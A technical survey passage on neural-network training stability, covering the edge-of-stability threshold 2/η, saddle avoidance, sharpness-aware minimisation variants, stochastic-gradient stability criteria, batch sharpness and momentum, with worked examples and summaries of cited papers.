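0 ≤ λ ≤ 2/η.

Bolte and colleagues use the term "eigenvalue filtering" for this exclusion of all other limit points. The thresholds for heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum extend to non-quadratic losses in the same way.

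The theorem applies only to runs that converge, so it doesn't cover runs that keep oscillating at the edge of stability, or runs whose weights grow forever, as can happen when a network trained with cross-entropy classifies all its training data correctly. It also doesn't determine how close to the threshold the sharpness will end up. In experiments ρ(J) often rises to about 1, but Bolte and colleagues note that nobody has proved this for neural networks.

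### Why runs miss unstable fixed points

On the quadratic with curvatures 20 and 1, at η = 0.11, the displacement in the steep direction grows by a factor of 1.2 per step unless it is exactly zero. Only starting points on a line through the minimum therefore converge to it, and this line has zero area. On a loss that is not quadratic, the line becomes a curve. By the centre-stable manifold theorem, a classical result about dynamical systems, every unstable fixed point has a small ball around it in which all the states that never leave the ball lie on one surface. This surface has at least one dimension fewer than the whole space, so it has zero volume.

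A run that converges to an unstable point eventually enters this ball and stays there. From then on it is on the thin surface, so it started from a state that some number of updates carries onto the surface. Countably many such balls can cover all the unstable points, even if those points form a continuous curve. It remains to show that if a set has no volume, neither does the set of states that one update carries into it. The bad starts then lie in a countable union of sets without volume, so they have no volume either.

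This last step fails if the update collapses a whole region onto a single point. Muşat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, construct a smooth loss that equals ½(x² − y²) near the origin and ½(x² + y²) at distances greater than 2 from it. The origin is a saddle, and therefore unstable, but at η = 1 gradient descent moves every point farther than 2 from the origin onto the saddle in one step. Changing η slightly removes the problem. At η = 0.99, each of these points moves to a hundredth of its former distance from the origin, so the region's image still has positive area.

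For gradient descent, such a collapse requires the Jacobian I − ηH to be singular throughout a region, so 1/η must be an eigenvalue of the Hessian H at every point there. At any one point, the determinant of I − ηH is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so only finitely many learning rates make it zero. Therefore, for almost every η, the points where the Jacobian is singular have zero total volume, which is enough for the backward step to work.

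Muşat and Boumal assume only that the loss has continuous second derivatives. Bolte and colleagues also assume that the loss is definable, which lets them show that there are only finitely many exceptional learning rates. In logic, a function is called definable if its graph has a simple enough geometry, which rules out endless oscillation such as that of a sine wave over the whole line. Polynomials, exponentials, logarithms, ReLU and softmax are all definable, as is any function built by composing or differentiating them. The training losses of ordinary networks are therefore definable.

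Smoothness is the more restrictive condition, because the loss of a ReLU network has a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) proves the backward step at almost every learning rate for networks with fully connected, convolutional or attention layers and any piecewise analytic activation, including ReLU. Together with the thin-surface argument, this result extends the filter to ReLU networks whose loss is smooth around the limit.

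### From saddles to sharp minima

Optimisation researchers first used this argument to explain why gradient descent does not get stuck at saddles. In 2016, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that gradient descent almost never converges to an isolated strict saddle. A strict saddle is a critical point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. A 2017 result extended this to saddles that form continuous sets. Both proofs assume a learning rate η below 1/M, where M bounds the size of the curvature everywhere. This guarantees that the update never collapses a region, but it also puts the threshold 2/η above 2M, so no minimum can be too sharp for gradient descent to converge to. The theorems therefore give only the lower half of the filter, λ ≥ 0.

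In *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent*, Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) applied the argument to minima that are too sharp for the learning rate. They assumed, without proving it for any network, that the backward step works. In *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024) proved that it does for linear networks with squared error. They also showed that above a critical learning rate every minimum of such a network is too sharp, so gradient descent fails to converge from almost every starting point.

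Most training runs change the learning rate η on a schedule. *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (Muşat and Boumal, 2026) extends saddle avoidance to schedules fixed in advance, including some that shrink η to zero. In principle, alternating between updates that are each unstable at a point could still carry every start onto that point. The paper gives an example of two matrices that each expand some direction but whose product, in a suitable order, is zero. This cannot happen with gradient descent at a saddle, because I − ηH has the same eigenvectors for every η. However, as η shrinks to zero, 2/η grows without limit, so the stability condition no longer rules out sharp minima, only points where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

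Saddle avoidance does not guarantee convergence to a minimum, because it excludes only points where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. A run can still converge to a point where the smallest eigenvalue is zero, even if that point is not a minimum. On the loss x³, for example, gradient descent with a small learning rate converges to 0 from small positive starting points. The slope and curvature are both zero there, but the loss is lower at every negative x. Saddle avoidance also does not limit how long a run can stay near a saddle. Muşat and Boumal cite an analysis in which runs from some sets of starting points with positive volume take exponentially many steps to leave a saddle.

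### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, aims for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. At each step it moves a distance r directly uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies this gradient at the original point:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ + r∇L(θₜ)/‖∇L(θₜ)‖)

At a critical point the uphill direction is undefined, and it flips as the parameters pass through, so the update is not continuous and the theorem does not apply. Bolte and colleagues therefore study the unnormalised form, which leaves out the division:

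θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ + r∇L(θₜ))

The uphill move now has length r‖∇L‖, which shrinks to zero near a minimum.

Consider a displacement x from a minimum along an eigenvector with curvature λ. The slope there is λx, so the uphill move increases the displacement to (1 + rλ)x, where the slope is λ(1 + rλ)x. One step therefore multiplies x by 1 − ηλ(1 + rλ), and a minimum passes the filter only if

λ(1 + rλ) ≤ 2/η, or equivalently λ ≤ (√(1 + 8r/η) − 1)/(2r).

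With η = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the limit is 10, compared with 20 for gradient descent. At a curvature of 10, the uphill move doubles the displacement, so the gradient is as large as it would be at a curvature of 20 without the move. For small η the limit is roughly √(2/(ηr)), so reducing η by a factor of 100 raises the limit only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for gradient descent.

Bolte and colleagues designed two stricter variants to illustrate the theorem, and do not recommend either for practical use. The two-step variant makes two uphill moves before it computes the gradient, which increases the displacement to (1 + rλ)²x. The Hessian variant multiplies the gradient by the Hessian before moving uphill, which gives (1 + rλ²)x. The corresponding limits are

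λ(1 + rλ)² ≤ 2/η for the two-step variant,

λ(1 + rλ²) ≤ 2/η for the Hessian variant.

With the same η and r, these give about 7.0 and 5.3. The Hessian variant is not always the strictest, because at curvatures below 1 it takes a smaller uphill step than ordinary unnormalised SAM.

### Four filters on one curve of minima

A network with one hidden unit and two weights, x and y, multiplies its input by xy. Training it to map 1 to 1 with squared error gives the loss ½(xy − 1)², whose minima form the curve xy = 1. On that curve, the Hessian has diagonal entries y² and x² and off-diagonal entries 1. Its determinant is x²y² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other is the sum of the diagonal, x² + y². The table shows which stretch of the curve passes each filter at η = 0.1 and r = 0.1. Each stretch has a mirror image with both weights negative.

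| Method | Highest sharpness at the limit | Range of x, with y = 1/x |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 20 | 0.22 to 4.47 |
| Unnormalised SAM | 10 | 0.32 to 3.15 |
| Two-step variant | 7.0 | 0.38 to 2.61 |
| Hessian variant | 5.3 | 0.44 to 2.25 |

The minimum at x = 4, y = 0.25 has a sharpness of about 16, so it passes the filter for gradient descent but not for the three SAM methods. The minimum at x = y = 1 has a sharpness of 2 and passes all four. Both minima satisfy xy = 1, as does every other point on the curve, so the network returns its input unchanged whichever one the optimiser reaches. The filters therefore restrict which weights an optimiser can converge to without affecting the network's predictions on new data.

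No single point on the curve has a positive chance of being the limit, because there are infinitely many points nearby. Chemnitz and colleagues therefore ask whether an optimiser can converge to a point within an arbitrarily short stretch of the curve around a given minimum. They prove that gradient descent does this from a set of starting points with positive volume if the minimum is strictly inside the allowed range. No minimum has a sharpness below 2, so the range is empty when η is above 1.

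The filter doesn't predict where in the range a run will end. In *Minimal sharpness and l2 norm at stable learning rates*, Gonon, Muşat and colleagues (2026) ran gradient descent on this loss from a grid of starting points within 3 of the origin. At every stable learning rate they tried, the median final sharpness was close to 2, the lowest possible value. Almost no runs spent late training near the edge of stability when η was below 0.9, but nearly all did when η was close to 1, where even the flattest minima are close to the threshold.

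At η = 0.1, the sharpness limit of 20 would have made no difference to these starts. Gradient flow keeps x² − y² constant, and the sharpness at a minimum equals √((x² − y²)² + 4), so no start in this disc could lead gradient flow to a sharpness above 9.2. Gradient descent multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²(xy − 1)² at each step, which usually brings the weights closer in magnitude and makes the minimum flatter. On this loss, gradient descent therefore tends to reach flat solutions because of the path it takes, and the stability threshold matters only at the largest learning rates.

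### Attractive saddles and new fixed points

The extra factor in SAM's condition can make directions of negative curvature stable. If λ is below −1/r, then 1 + rλ is negative, so the product λ(1 + rλ) is positive. In this case, SAM's uphill move passes the top of the hill and lands on the other side, where the downhill direction points away from the starting side. SAM then applies that downhill step at the original point, which moves the parameters towards the top.

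The loss ½(xy − 1)² has a saddle at the origin, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. At r = 0.1, unnormalised SAM moves away from the saddle because the product λ(1 + rλ) is −0.9 for λ = −1, so displacements in that direction grow. At r = 2, the products are 3 for λ = 1 and 1 for λ = −1. With η = 0.1, each step then multiplies the displacements by 0.7 and 0.9, so runs that start near the saddle converge to it, where the loss is 0.5. The stability condition for the two-step variant rules out negative eigenvalues except λ = −1/r, and the condition for the Hessian variant rules out all of them.

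Unnormalised SAM can also stop where the gradient of the loss is not zero. This happens when the uphill move lands exactly on a critical point, because the update uses the gradient there, which is zero. Bolte and colleagues give an example with one parameter x. The loss is 0 for x ≤ 1 and −(K/3)(x − 1)³ for x > 1. If K = 10 and r = 0.1, the uphill move from any x ≥ 2 lands on the flat part, so all these points are fixed points even though the loss falls more and more steeply as x increases. Both variants of SAM can have false fixed points of this kind. The SAM methods still reduced the loss in the paper's network experiments, which suggests that these points matter little in practice.

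### An edge that moves with the gradient

For normalised SAM, Long and Bartlett (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability*, calculated when a single step is certain to reduce a quadratic loss with no negative curvature. If g is the current gradient, the sharpness S must satisfy

S < (‖g‖/(2r))(√(1 + 8r/(η‖g‖)) − 1).

The edge of stability for normalised SAM is the one for unnormalised SAM with r replaced by r/‖g‖, where g is the gradient. At η = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the edge is 10 when the gradient has length 1, but only 1.4 when it has length 0.01. The edge falls to zero as the gradient vanishes, so normalised SAM cannot settle at any minimum with positive curvature.

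On a one-parameter quadratic with curvature λ below 2/η, normalised SAM ends up alternating between two points at distance ηλr/(2 − ηλ) from the minimum. The gradient norm at these points is exactly the value that puts Long and Bartlett's edge at λ. Because the gradient norm changes with the curvature in this way, a run can be at the edge with any curvature below 2/η, so being at the edge is not by itself evidence that SAM has found a flatter region.

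Their experiments provide separate evidence for that. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with squared error and full-batch gradients. At r = 0.1, the sharpness closely followed the predicted edge and was about a tenth of its value under gradient descent at a similar training loss. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network reached SAM's edge even at learning rates too low for gradient descent to reach 2/η. In both tasks, the sharpness was already low while the loss was still high, so SAM does not first fit the data and then drift along the minima to a flatter one. The sharpness of a small language model trained on Shakespeare with small batches also largely matched the formula.

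Two later analyses linearise SAM near a minimum for training with small batches. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) replaces the gradient's length with a constant c, so that SAM behaves as if the Hessian were H(I + (r/c)H). The stability condition is then the one for unnormalised SAM with radius r/c, plus a requirement that the noise die down. Chang and Khanna also find that a solution is less stable if its curvature comes from a few examples than if all examples share it, and that SAM strengthens this effect. Using a constant makes the problem tractable, but it removes the dependence on the gradient's length that keeps normalised SAM from settling.

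Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, keep that dependence and derive the bound

S ≤ ∛(bΓ/(2rη²))

for linearly stable minima, where b is the batch size and Γ is an upper limit on the expected gradient length. They assume squared error and a perfect fit to the data, and neglect the full-batch gradient next to the gradients of single examples. To test the bound, they trained 900 image classifiers on CIFAR-100, using two architectures, five batch sizes and five learning rates. A larger r generally went with a smaller top eigenvalue, although very large values reduced test accuracy. This supports the direction of the effect more than the cube root. The bound also becomes infinite as r approaches zero, so it does not reduce to the limit for training without SAM.

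### Testing the filter on networks

Bolte and colleagues tested their predictions on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers using cross-entropy, batches of 128 images and η = 0.01, both without momentum and with momentum β = 0.9. For each SAM method, they took the three largest values of r at which training still worked, kept the most accurate run, and measured its three largest Hessian eigenvalues at the end of training. They repeated every setting three times. At this learning rate without momentum, the limit on the top Hessian eigenvalue is 200 for gradient descent and 40 for unnormalised SAM with r = 0.1.

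On both data sets, unnormalised SAM and its two variants generally ended at flatter solutions than the corresponding methods without SAM. Normalised SAM did too, although the theorem does not cover it. The runs also used ReLU activations and random batches, which the theorem does not cover either, so they test only whether its predictions hold qualitatively.

The differences were smaller for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum, especially between unnormalised SAM and the two-step variant. The two stricter variants failed to train unless r was very small, so Bolte and colleagues set r = 0.001 for every method. With r this small, the methods can rule out few additional solutions. They left out batch normalisation because Foret and colleagues had suggested that it makes the Hessian harder to interpret. Bolte and colleagues add that SAM and its variants do not reach flatter solutions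 in practice in networks with batch normalisation.

A further experiment used full-batch steps instead of random batches to train a ReLU network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, again with cross-entropy, for 10,000 steps at η = 0.01. The value of r was tuned separately for each method, and the table gives the limits that follow from the values tried.

| Method | Values of r | Limit on sharpness |
|---|---|---|
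| Gradient descent | – | 200 |
| Unnormalised SAM | 0.05 to 0.2 | 54 to 29 |
| Two-step variant | 0.001 to 0.005 | 151 to 93 |
| Hessian variant | 0.001 to 0.005 | 53 to 32 |

All four methods ended with sharpness well below the limit, though within the same order of magnitude. Unnormalised SAM reached the flattest solutions because it could train with a much larger r than its variants. Bolte and colleagues take the result as a sign that the bounds are predictive. The result is consistent with the theorem, but the gap is large enough that something other than the filter may have determined the final sharpness. Sharpness also tends to fall late in training with cross-entropy for reasons unrelated to the filter.

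The experiments disagree with the theory most clearly on momentum. Every limit contains the factor 1 + β, so at η = 0.01, momentum of 0.9 raises the limit for gradient descent from 200 to 380. In the MNIST experiments, however, the top eigenvalues were smaller with momentum than without it. The full-batch experiment compared gradient descent only with the SAM methods, so it cannot resolve the discrepancy. Bolte and colleagues do not resolve it either, but they suspect that it comes from small-batch noise, which their theorem does not account for.

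## What replaces sharpness when gradients come from small batches?

Cohen and colleagues found that under SGD the sharpness S does not always settle at a fixed value, and that smaller batches lead to lower sharpness. The threshold 2/η follows from applying the same matrix, I − ηH, at every step. With small batches the matrix changes from step to step, and definitions of stability that agree for gradient descent give different limits on η.

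### Three kinds of stability

Suppose a network fits every training example exactly at θ*. Each example's gradient is then zero there, so θ* is a fixed point whichever batch comes up. A step on a batch multiplies a small displacement by I − ηH_B, where H_B is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. After t steps, the displacement has gone through a product of t random matrices. We can ask three different things of it:

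- Stability in the mean requires the average displacement over all possible runs to stay bounded.
- Mean-square stability requires the average squared length of the displacement to stay bounded.
- Almost-sure stability requires the displacement to shrink to zero with probability 1.

A simple problem has one parameter x and two examples, with losses ½x² and (3/2)x². Their curvatures are 1 and 3, so the sharpness of the average loss is 2. With batches of one example and learning rate η, each step multiplies x by 1 − η or 1 − 3η with equal probability.

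The average multiplier is 1 − 2η, as in gradient descent, so the mean of x is stable for η below 1. The average squared multiplier is 1 − 4η + 5η², which is below 1 only if η is below 0.8. In a long run each example comes up about half the time, so a typical pair of steps multiplies x by (1 − η)(1 − 3η), whose absolute value is below 1 for η below 4/3.

At η = 0.9, a step on the first example multiplies x by 0.1 and a step on the second multiplies it by −1.7. After 20 steps, the average displacement is about 1% of its starting value. In a run that draws each example ten times, the displacement is 0.000002% of its starting value. Yet the average squared displacement has grown about 1,700-fold. About 93% of that average comes from the one run in a million that draws the second example 20 times in a row, in which x grows 40,000-fold. On an exact quadratic, even that run would almost surely converge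 later. On a real loss, growth that large could move the parameters out of the region where the quadratic approximation holds, so the mean-square limit may matter even though nearly every run satisfies the weaker one.

In *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, Chemnitz and Engel (2025) base almost-sure stability on the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average growth per step of the logarithm of the displacement. With one parameter, it is the average of log|1 − ηaᵢ| over the examples' curvatures aᵢ, which is −0.89 in the example at η = 0.9. With many parameters, the exponent usually has no simple formula, but it has the same value for almost every sequence of batches. They prove that if the exponent is negative, SGD has a positive chance of converging to a point arbitrarily close to the minimum. If it is positive, SGD has zero probability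 of converging to any point within some neighbourhood of the minimum. The proof covers networks with one output, batches of one example, and minima that meet a mild regularity condition. It does not extend to cross-entropy, because no finite parameters bring that loss to zero.

Under almost-sure stability, SGD can become stable again as the learning rate rises. If the two curvatures are 1 and 10, SGD converges for η below 0.23, fails above that, and converges again between 0.87 and 1.1, where the step on the flatter example lands almost exactly on the minimum. Under the mean-square criterion, SGD is unstable at every η above the limit. SGD can also converge to a saddle, at a point where the average loss curves downwards. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) analyses this case using the sign of the Lyapunov exponent. With curvatures 1 and −1.2,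 for example, gradient descent moves away from x = 0 at every learning rate, but SGD at η = 0.5 multiplies x by 0.5 or 1.6, so a typical pair of steps shrinks it by a fifth. The paper also shows that this cannot happen if η is small enough. In this example, SGD leaves x = 0 when η is below 0.17. The guarantee that gradient descent avoids saddles therefore does not extend to SGD at larger learning rates.

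### Variation between examples

The mean-square limit depends on how much curvature varies between examples. Wu, Ma and E, in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, derived the condition for one parameter. If the curvatures have mean a and standard deviation s, single-example SGD is stable when

(1 − ηa)² + η²s² ≤ 1

They call s the non-uniformity. For batches of B out of n examples, s² is multiplied by c = (n − B)/(B(n − 1)), which is about 1/B when the data set is much larger than the batch. Solving for the learning rate gives

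η ≤ 2a/(a² + cs²)

One illustration has two minima, at x = 0 and x = 1, with the same average curvature of 2. Both training examples have curvature 2 at x = 0, while their curvatures at x = 1 are 0.2 and 3.8. Gradient descent with η = 0.7 is stable at both minima. SGD with the same learning rate, started 0.00001 from x = 1, moved away and converged to x = 0. SGD is also unstable at x = 1 under the almost-sure criterion, because the multipliers there are 0.86 and −1.66, and their product has magnitude greater than 1.

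For models with many parameters, Wu and colleagues proved a sufficient condition for stability and simplified it to two limits, S ≤ 2/η and s ≤ √B/η, where s² is the largest eigenvalue of the variance of the per-example Hessians. The limit on s predicted their experiments well, although exceeding it does not prove that a minimum is unstable, because the condition is only sufficient. Gradient descent at η = 0.1 on 1,000 clothing images reached a solution with S = 19.7 and s = 45.2. The limit on s is 10 for batches of one and 20 for batches of four, and SGD with either batch size left the solution within a few steps. On a version of the data with some random labels, s was 51.7, and SGD with batches of 100, for which the limit is 100, stayed at the solution.

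A smaller batch tightens only the limit on the non-uniformity s, which does not explain why the sharpness S also falls. Wu and colleagues found that s and S were roughly proportional in three kinds of network, so a solution with low non-uniformity was usually also flat. Their theory does not explain this proportionality.

### From one eigenvalue to the whole spectrum

Later bounds use the structure of the gradient noise. With squared error, an example's gradient is its error times the gradient of the network's output. The noise is therefore strongest where the loss curves most, and it fades as the fit improves. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) turns this alignment into a limit on the Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If the covariance of a single example's gradient noise is about 2L·H, where L is the current loss, the noise in one step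 adds about

η²‖H‖_F² L/B

to the expected loss. When ‖H‖_F exceeds √B/η, each step adds more loss than there was before it, so the loss cannot shrink.

*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) bounds the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, by 2/η, regardless of the size of the model or data set. This bound can be much stricter than the stability condition for gradient descent. At a minimum with 100 equal eigenvalues, gradient descent is stable if each is at most 2/η, but the trace bound requires each to be at most 0.02/η.

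The exact mean-square limit for any batch size comes from Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*. They follow the average product of every pair of displacement coordinates, which evolves linearly from step to step. The limit on η is again 2 divided by a largest eigenvalue, but of a matrix built from both the average Hessian and the Hessians of individual examples. For one parameter this gives 2a/(a² + cs²), as before. In general the matrix has as many rows as the square of the number of parameters, or 253 million for a network of only 15,910 parameters. They therefore also derive two simpler conditions that every stable minimum must satisfy:

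η ≤ 2S/(S² + cV)

η ≤ 2Tr(H)/((1 − c)‖H‖_F² + cF)

V is the variance across examples of the curvature along the top eigenvector, and F is the average of ‖Hᵢ‖_F² over the examples' Hessians Hᵢ. The second condition gives the trace bound. For a model with one output trained on squared error, at a perfect fit each Hᵢ has a single non-zero eigenvalue, so ‖Hᵢ‖_F equals its trace and F is at least Tr(H)². For batches of one, c is 1 and the condition becomes η ≤ 2/Tr(H). For larger batches, the trace can be as large as 2/(cη), or about 2B/η.

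Mulayoff and Michaeli also prove that a smaller batch never raises the limit on η. SGD with batch size B has the same limit as a method that takes a single-example step with probability c and a full-batch step otherwise. They conclude that even moderate batches bring the limit close to that of gradient descent. How close depends on how much the examples differ. In the problem with curvatures 1 and 3, batches of eight from a large data set would give 97% of the full-batch limit. If s² were five times a², they would give only 62%.

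If the network cannot fit every example, gradient noise remains at the minimum and the parameters keep wandering around it. Mulayoff and Michaeli derive a limit on the learning rate for this case too, as long as no example's loss curves downwards. The wandering grows without bound if the learning rate is above this limit. Once the learning rate is below the limit, lowering it further reduces the wandering.

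### Random directions instead of random batches

Zeroth-order methods show that randomness can change the stability criterion even when every step uses the full data set. They estimate the slope along a random direction u by comparing the loss at two points, one on each side of the current point, without computing a gradient. This saves memory, so people use them to fine-tune large language models.

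On a quadratic, the estimate averages out to the true gradient, so the limit for stability in the mean is still 2/S. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability*, show that the mean-square limit is the value of η below 1/S that satisfies

Σ ηλᵢ/(2(1 − ηλᵢ)) = 1

with the sum over all Hessian eigenvalues λᵢ. It lies between 2/(Tr(H) + 2S) and 2/Tr(H). With 1,000 eigenvalues equal to 1, it is about 0.002, compared with 2 for gradient descent. A random direction almost always has a component along many eigenvectors, so the slope along one of them causes movement along all the others.

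In full-batch training of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the trace of the Hessian settled slightly below 2/η, while the top eigenvalue did not settle at the full-batch threshold. Song and colleagues found similar behaviour with momentum and with a zeroth-order version of Adam. Momentum lowers the mean-square limit on the learning rate here, to at most 2(1−β)/Tr(H), although it raises the limit for full-batch gradient descent.

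### Batch sharpness

The mean-square limits apply near a minimum and are hard to compute for a network in training. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that could be measured throughout a run. If g_B is the gradient on a batch, their batch sharpness is

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E‖g_B‖²

where E is the average over random batches. To second order, a step changes the loss on its own batch by −η‖g_B‖² + ½η²g_BᵀH_Bg_B. The average change is zero when batch sharpness equals 2/η. Above that value, steps on average raise the loss on the batches that produced them.

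Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a 14-layer ResNet with squared error on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Batch sharpness rose and then settled near 2/η at the batch sizes and learning rates they tried. S stopped rising at about the same time but at a lower value. This value was lower for smaller batches and approached its full-batch level for large ones. They saw the same behaviour on 32,000 images and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

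In further experiments, raising η or shrinking the batch during training caused a spike in the loss, after which batch sharpness returned to 2/η. S was below 2/η both before and after these changes, so the full-batch threshold would not have predicted a spike. Lowering η let sharpness rise again, but S ended lower than in a run that used the smaller η from the start.

A ratio near 2/η can be a by-product of noise, because SGD with a constant learning rate keeps jittering even in a very flat region. Once the average loss stops changing, the descent from the full gradient must balance the loss added by noisy steps, which forces E[g_BᵀHg_B]/‖∇L‖² to be about 2/η whatever the curvature. This ratio was near 2/η for most of training, even while the networks were still sharpening. Batch sharpness isn't forced to 2/η in this way. If each example has the loss ½(x − aᵢ)², where aᵢ is now the position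 of its minimum, batch sharpness is 1 at every learning rate. In the networks, changes to the settings caused spikes only after batch sharpness had reached 2/η.

The theory behind the measure is less secure. Andreyev and Beneventano state a theorem that, on a quadratic, the average squared batch gradient grows exponentially once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin proportional to η. In the problem with curvatures 1 and 3, batch sharpness is (1³ + 3³)/(1² + 3²) = 2.8, so it exceeds 2/η when η is above 0.71. Yet at η = 0.75 the average squared gradient shrinks by 19% per step. The margin cannot explain this, because multiplying both curvatures by 1,000 and dividing η by 1,000 makes the margin negligible without changing the dynamics. The theorem must therefore need a further condition.

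The later paper *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* defines batch sharpness slightly differently, as the average of g_BᵀH_Bg_B/‖g_B‖². In the same problem this average is 2, so it reaches 2/η only at η = 1, after mean-square stability has been lost at η = 0.8. That exact limit corresponds to a curvature of 2.5. With one parameter and a perfect fit, the curvature at the exact limit always lies between the two versions of batch sharpness or equals both. Either version can indicate roughly where instability begins.

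Batch sharpness also doesn't determine where S ends up. Andreyev and Beneventano found no power law linking the gap between S and 2/η to batch size, and the gap depended on the history of the run. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* derives a formula for the gap by adding noise to the equations for self-stabilisation. Noise along the top eigenvector enlarges the oscillation, which pushes sharpness down, so the balance between progressive sharpening and the oscillation moves to a sharpness below 2/η:

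S ≈ 2/η − ητ²‖∇S‖²/(4α)

Here τ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the top eigenvector and α is the rate of progressive sharpening. In the earlier valley example, where the threshold is 100, noise that moves x by about 0.45 per step would lower the sharpness to about 90. The paper reports that the predicted gaps agree quantitatively with those measured in CIFAR-10 networks.

An experiment by Andreyev and Beneventano is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They compared SGD at batch size 16 with full-batch gradient descent plus artificial noise. Gaussian noise did not keep S well below 2/η, whether it was equal in all directions or matched only the diagonal of SGD's noise covariance. Randomly reweighting the examples did, because it changes the Hessian at each step as well as the gradient. The formula includes only gradient noise, so it may leave out part of the cause.

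Andreyev and Beneventano tested only image classifiers. Chemnitz and Engel suggest tracking the Lyapunov exponent through training instead, but do not run the experiment themselves. Tracking it would require estimating the growth of long products of very large random matrices.

### Momentum has two plateaus

The 2026 momentum study found that heavy-ball momentum, which raises the threshold with full batches, lowers it with small ones. Batch sharpness settled near 2(1−β)/η for small batches and near the full-batch threshold of 2(1+β)/η for large ones, with a wide transition between them. At β = 0.9, the two levels differ 19-fold. With η = 0.005, they are 40 and 760, compared with 400 for SGD without momentum. Nesterov momentum had the same plateau for small batches and approached its own full-batch threshold for large ones. On 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, "small" meant batches of at most 16.

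Random errors in small-batch gradients accumulate in the momentum buffer, whereas the alternating gradients of full-batch training regularly cancel there. With small batches, the learning rate therefore acts more like η/(1−β). In one test with batches of four, a momentum run with η = 0.001 and β = 0.9 reached about the same sharpness as plain SGD with η = 0.01, though the two runs followed different paths.

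For one parameter, the study derives a limit that joins the two regimes. If the curvature of a batch has mean a and variance v, the largest stable learning rate satisfies

1/η = a/(2(1+β)) + v/(2a(1−β))

The table applies this to a large data set in which half the examples have curvature 1 and half have curvature 3.

| Batch size | Largest η without momentum | Largest η with β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
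| 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| 32 | 0.99 | 1.65 |
| All examples | 1.00 | 1.90 |

To test whether the plateaus in networks were real stability limits, the experimenters changed the settings partway through a run that used batches of 16, η = 0.004 and β = 0.9. Raising β to 0.95, raising η to 0.0067 and shrinking the batch each made the loss spike. The study calls batch sharpness an indicator here because nobody has proved that exceeding either plateau makes training with momentum unstable. The experiments used small networks trained with squared-error loss on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

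This could explain why Bolte and colleagues' MNIST runs ended flatter with momentum than without it. At their settings, the small-batch plateau is 20, well below the limit of 200 without momentum. That agrees with the direction of the difference they found, but their batches of 128 images may be too large for this explanation. By the one-parameter formula, momentum lowers the limit only if v exceeds a²(1−β)/(1+β), which is a²/19 at β = 0.9. With the values of S and s that Wu and colleagues measured on clothing images, v exceeds this threshold for batches smaller than about 100. The estimate is rough because the networks differ and s may overstate the variation along the top eigenvector.

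A simpler possible explanation is that the heavy-ball runs were further into the late phase, in which cross-entropy lowers sharpness anyway, since heavy ball with β = 0.9 moves up to ten times as fast at the same η. Measuring batch sharpness in the MNIST runs and comparing S at equal training loss would help to separate the two explanations.

### Does SGD lead to flat solutions?

The stability limits exclude sharp solutions, and more of them as the batch shrinks. They don't imply that SGD moves towards flatter solutions when it is already below the limit. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) study this question in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, using an exactly solvable deep linear network with noise in its training labels.

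At small learning rates, SGD behaves approximately as if it were minimising

L(θ) + (η/4)E‖g_B‖²

If the network cannot fit the label noise, the batch gradients do not vanish at a minimum. SGD then drifts along the set of minima towards the point where those gradients are smallest on average. This need not be the flattest point. The size of the gradients and the trace of the Hessian, which Xu and colleagues call sharpness, both depend on how sensitive each output is to the parameters, but the gradients give more weight to outputs with noisier labels, while the trace weights all outputs equally.

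Take a two-layer network with two inputs and two outputs that should learn to copy its inputs, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. At the flattest minimum, both layers can be the identity matrix. The trace is then 8 and the top eigenvalue is 2. If the label noise has standard deviation 1 on one output and 10 on the other, SGD favours a minimum with these weights:

| Output | First-layer weight | Second-layer weight |
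|---|---|---|
| Low label noise | 0.38 | 2.67 |
| High label noise | 1.19 | 0.84 |

The trace is now 18.7 and the top eigenvalue is 8.5. The small first-layer weight reduces the noise in the second layer's gradients. The large second-layer weight that compensates for the small one adds little noise because the errors on that output are small. If both outputs were equally noisy, SGD would favour the flattest minimum.

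Xu and colleagues also found that the trace was larger when the label noise was more unequal in small nonlinear networks, including a recurrent network and a Transformer. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpening stopped. They also point out that a rise or fall in sharpness during training is weak evidence of a preference, because it depends on the starting point. A network that starts flatter than the solution it reaches has to become sharper.

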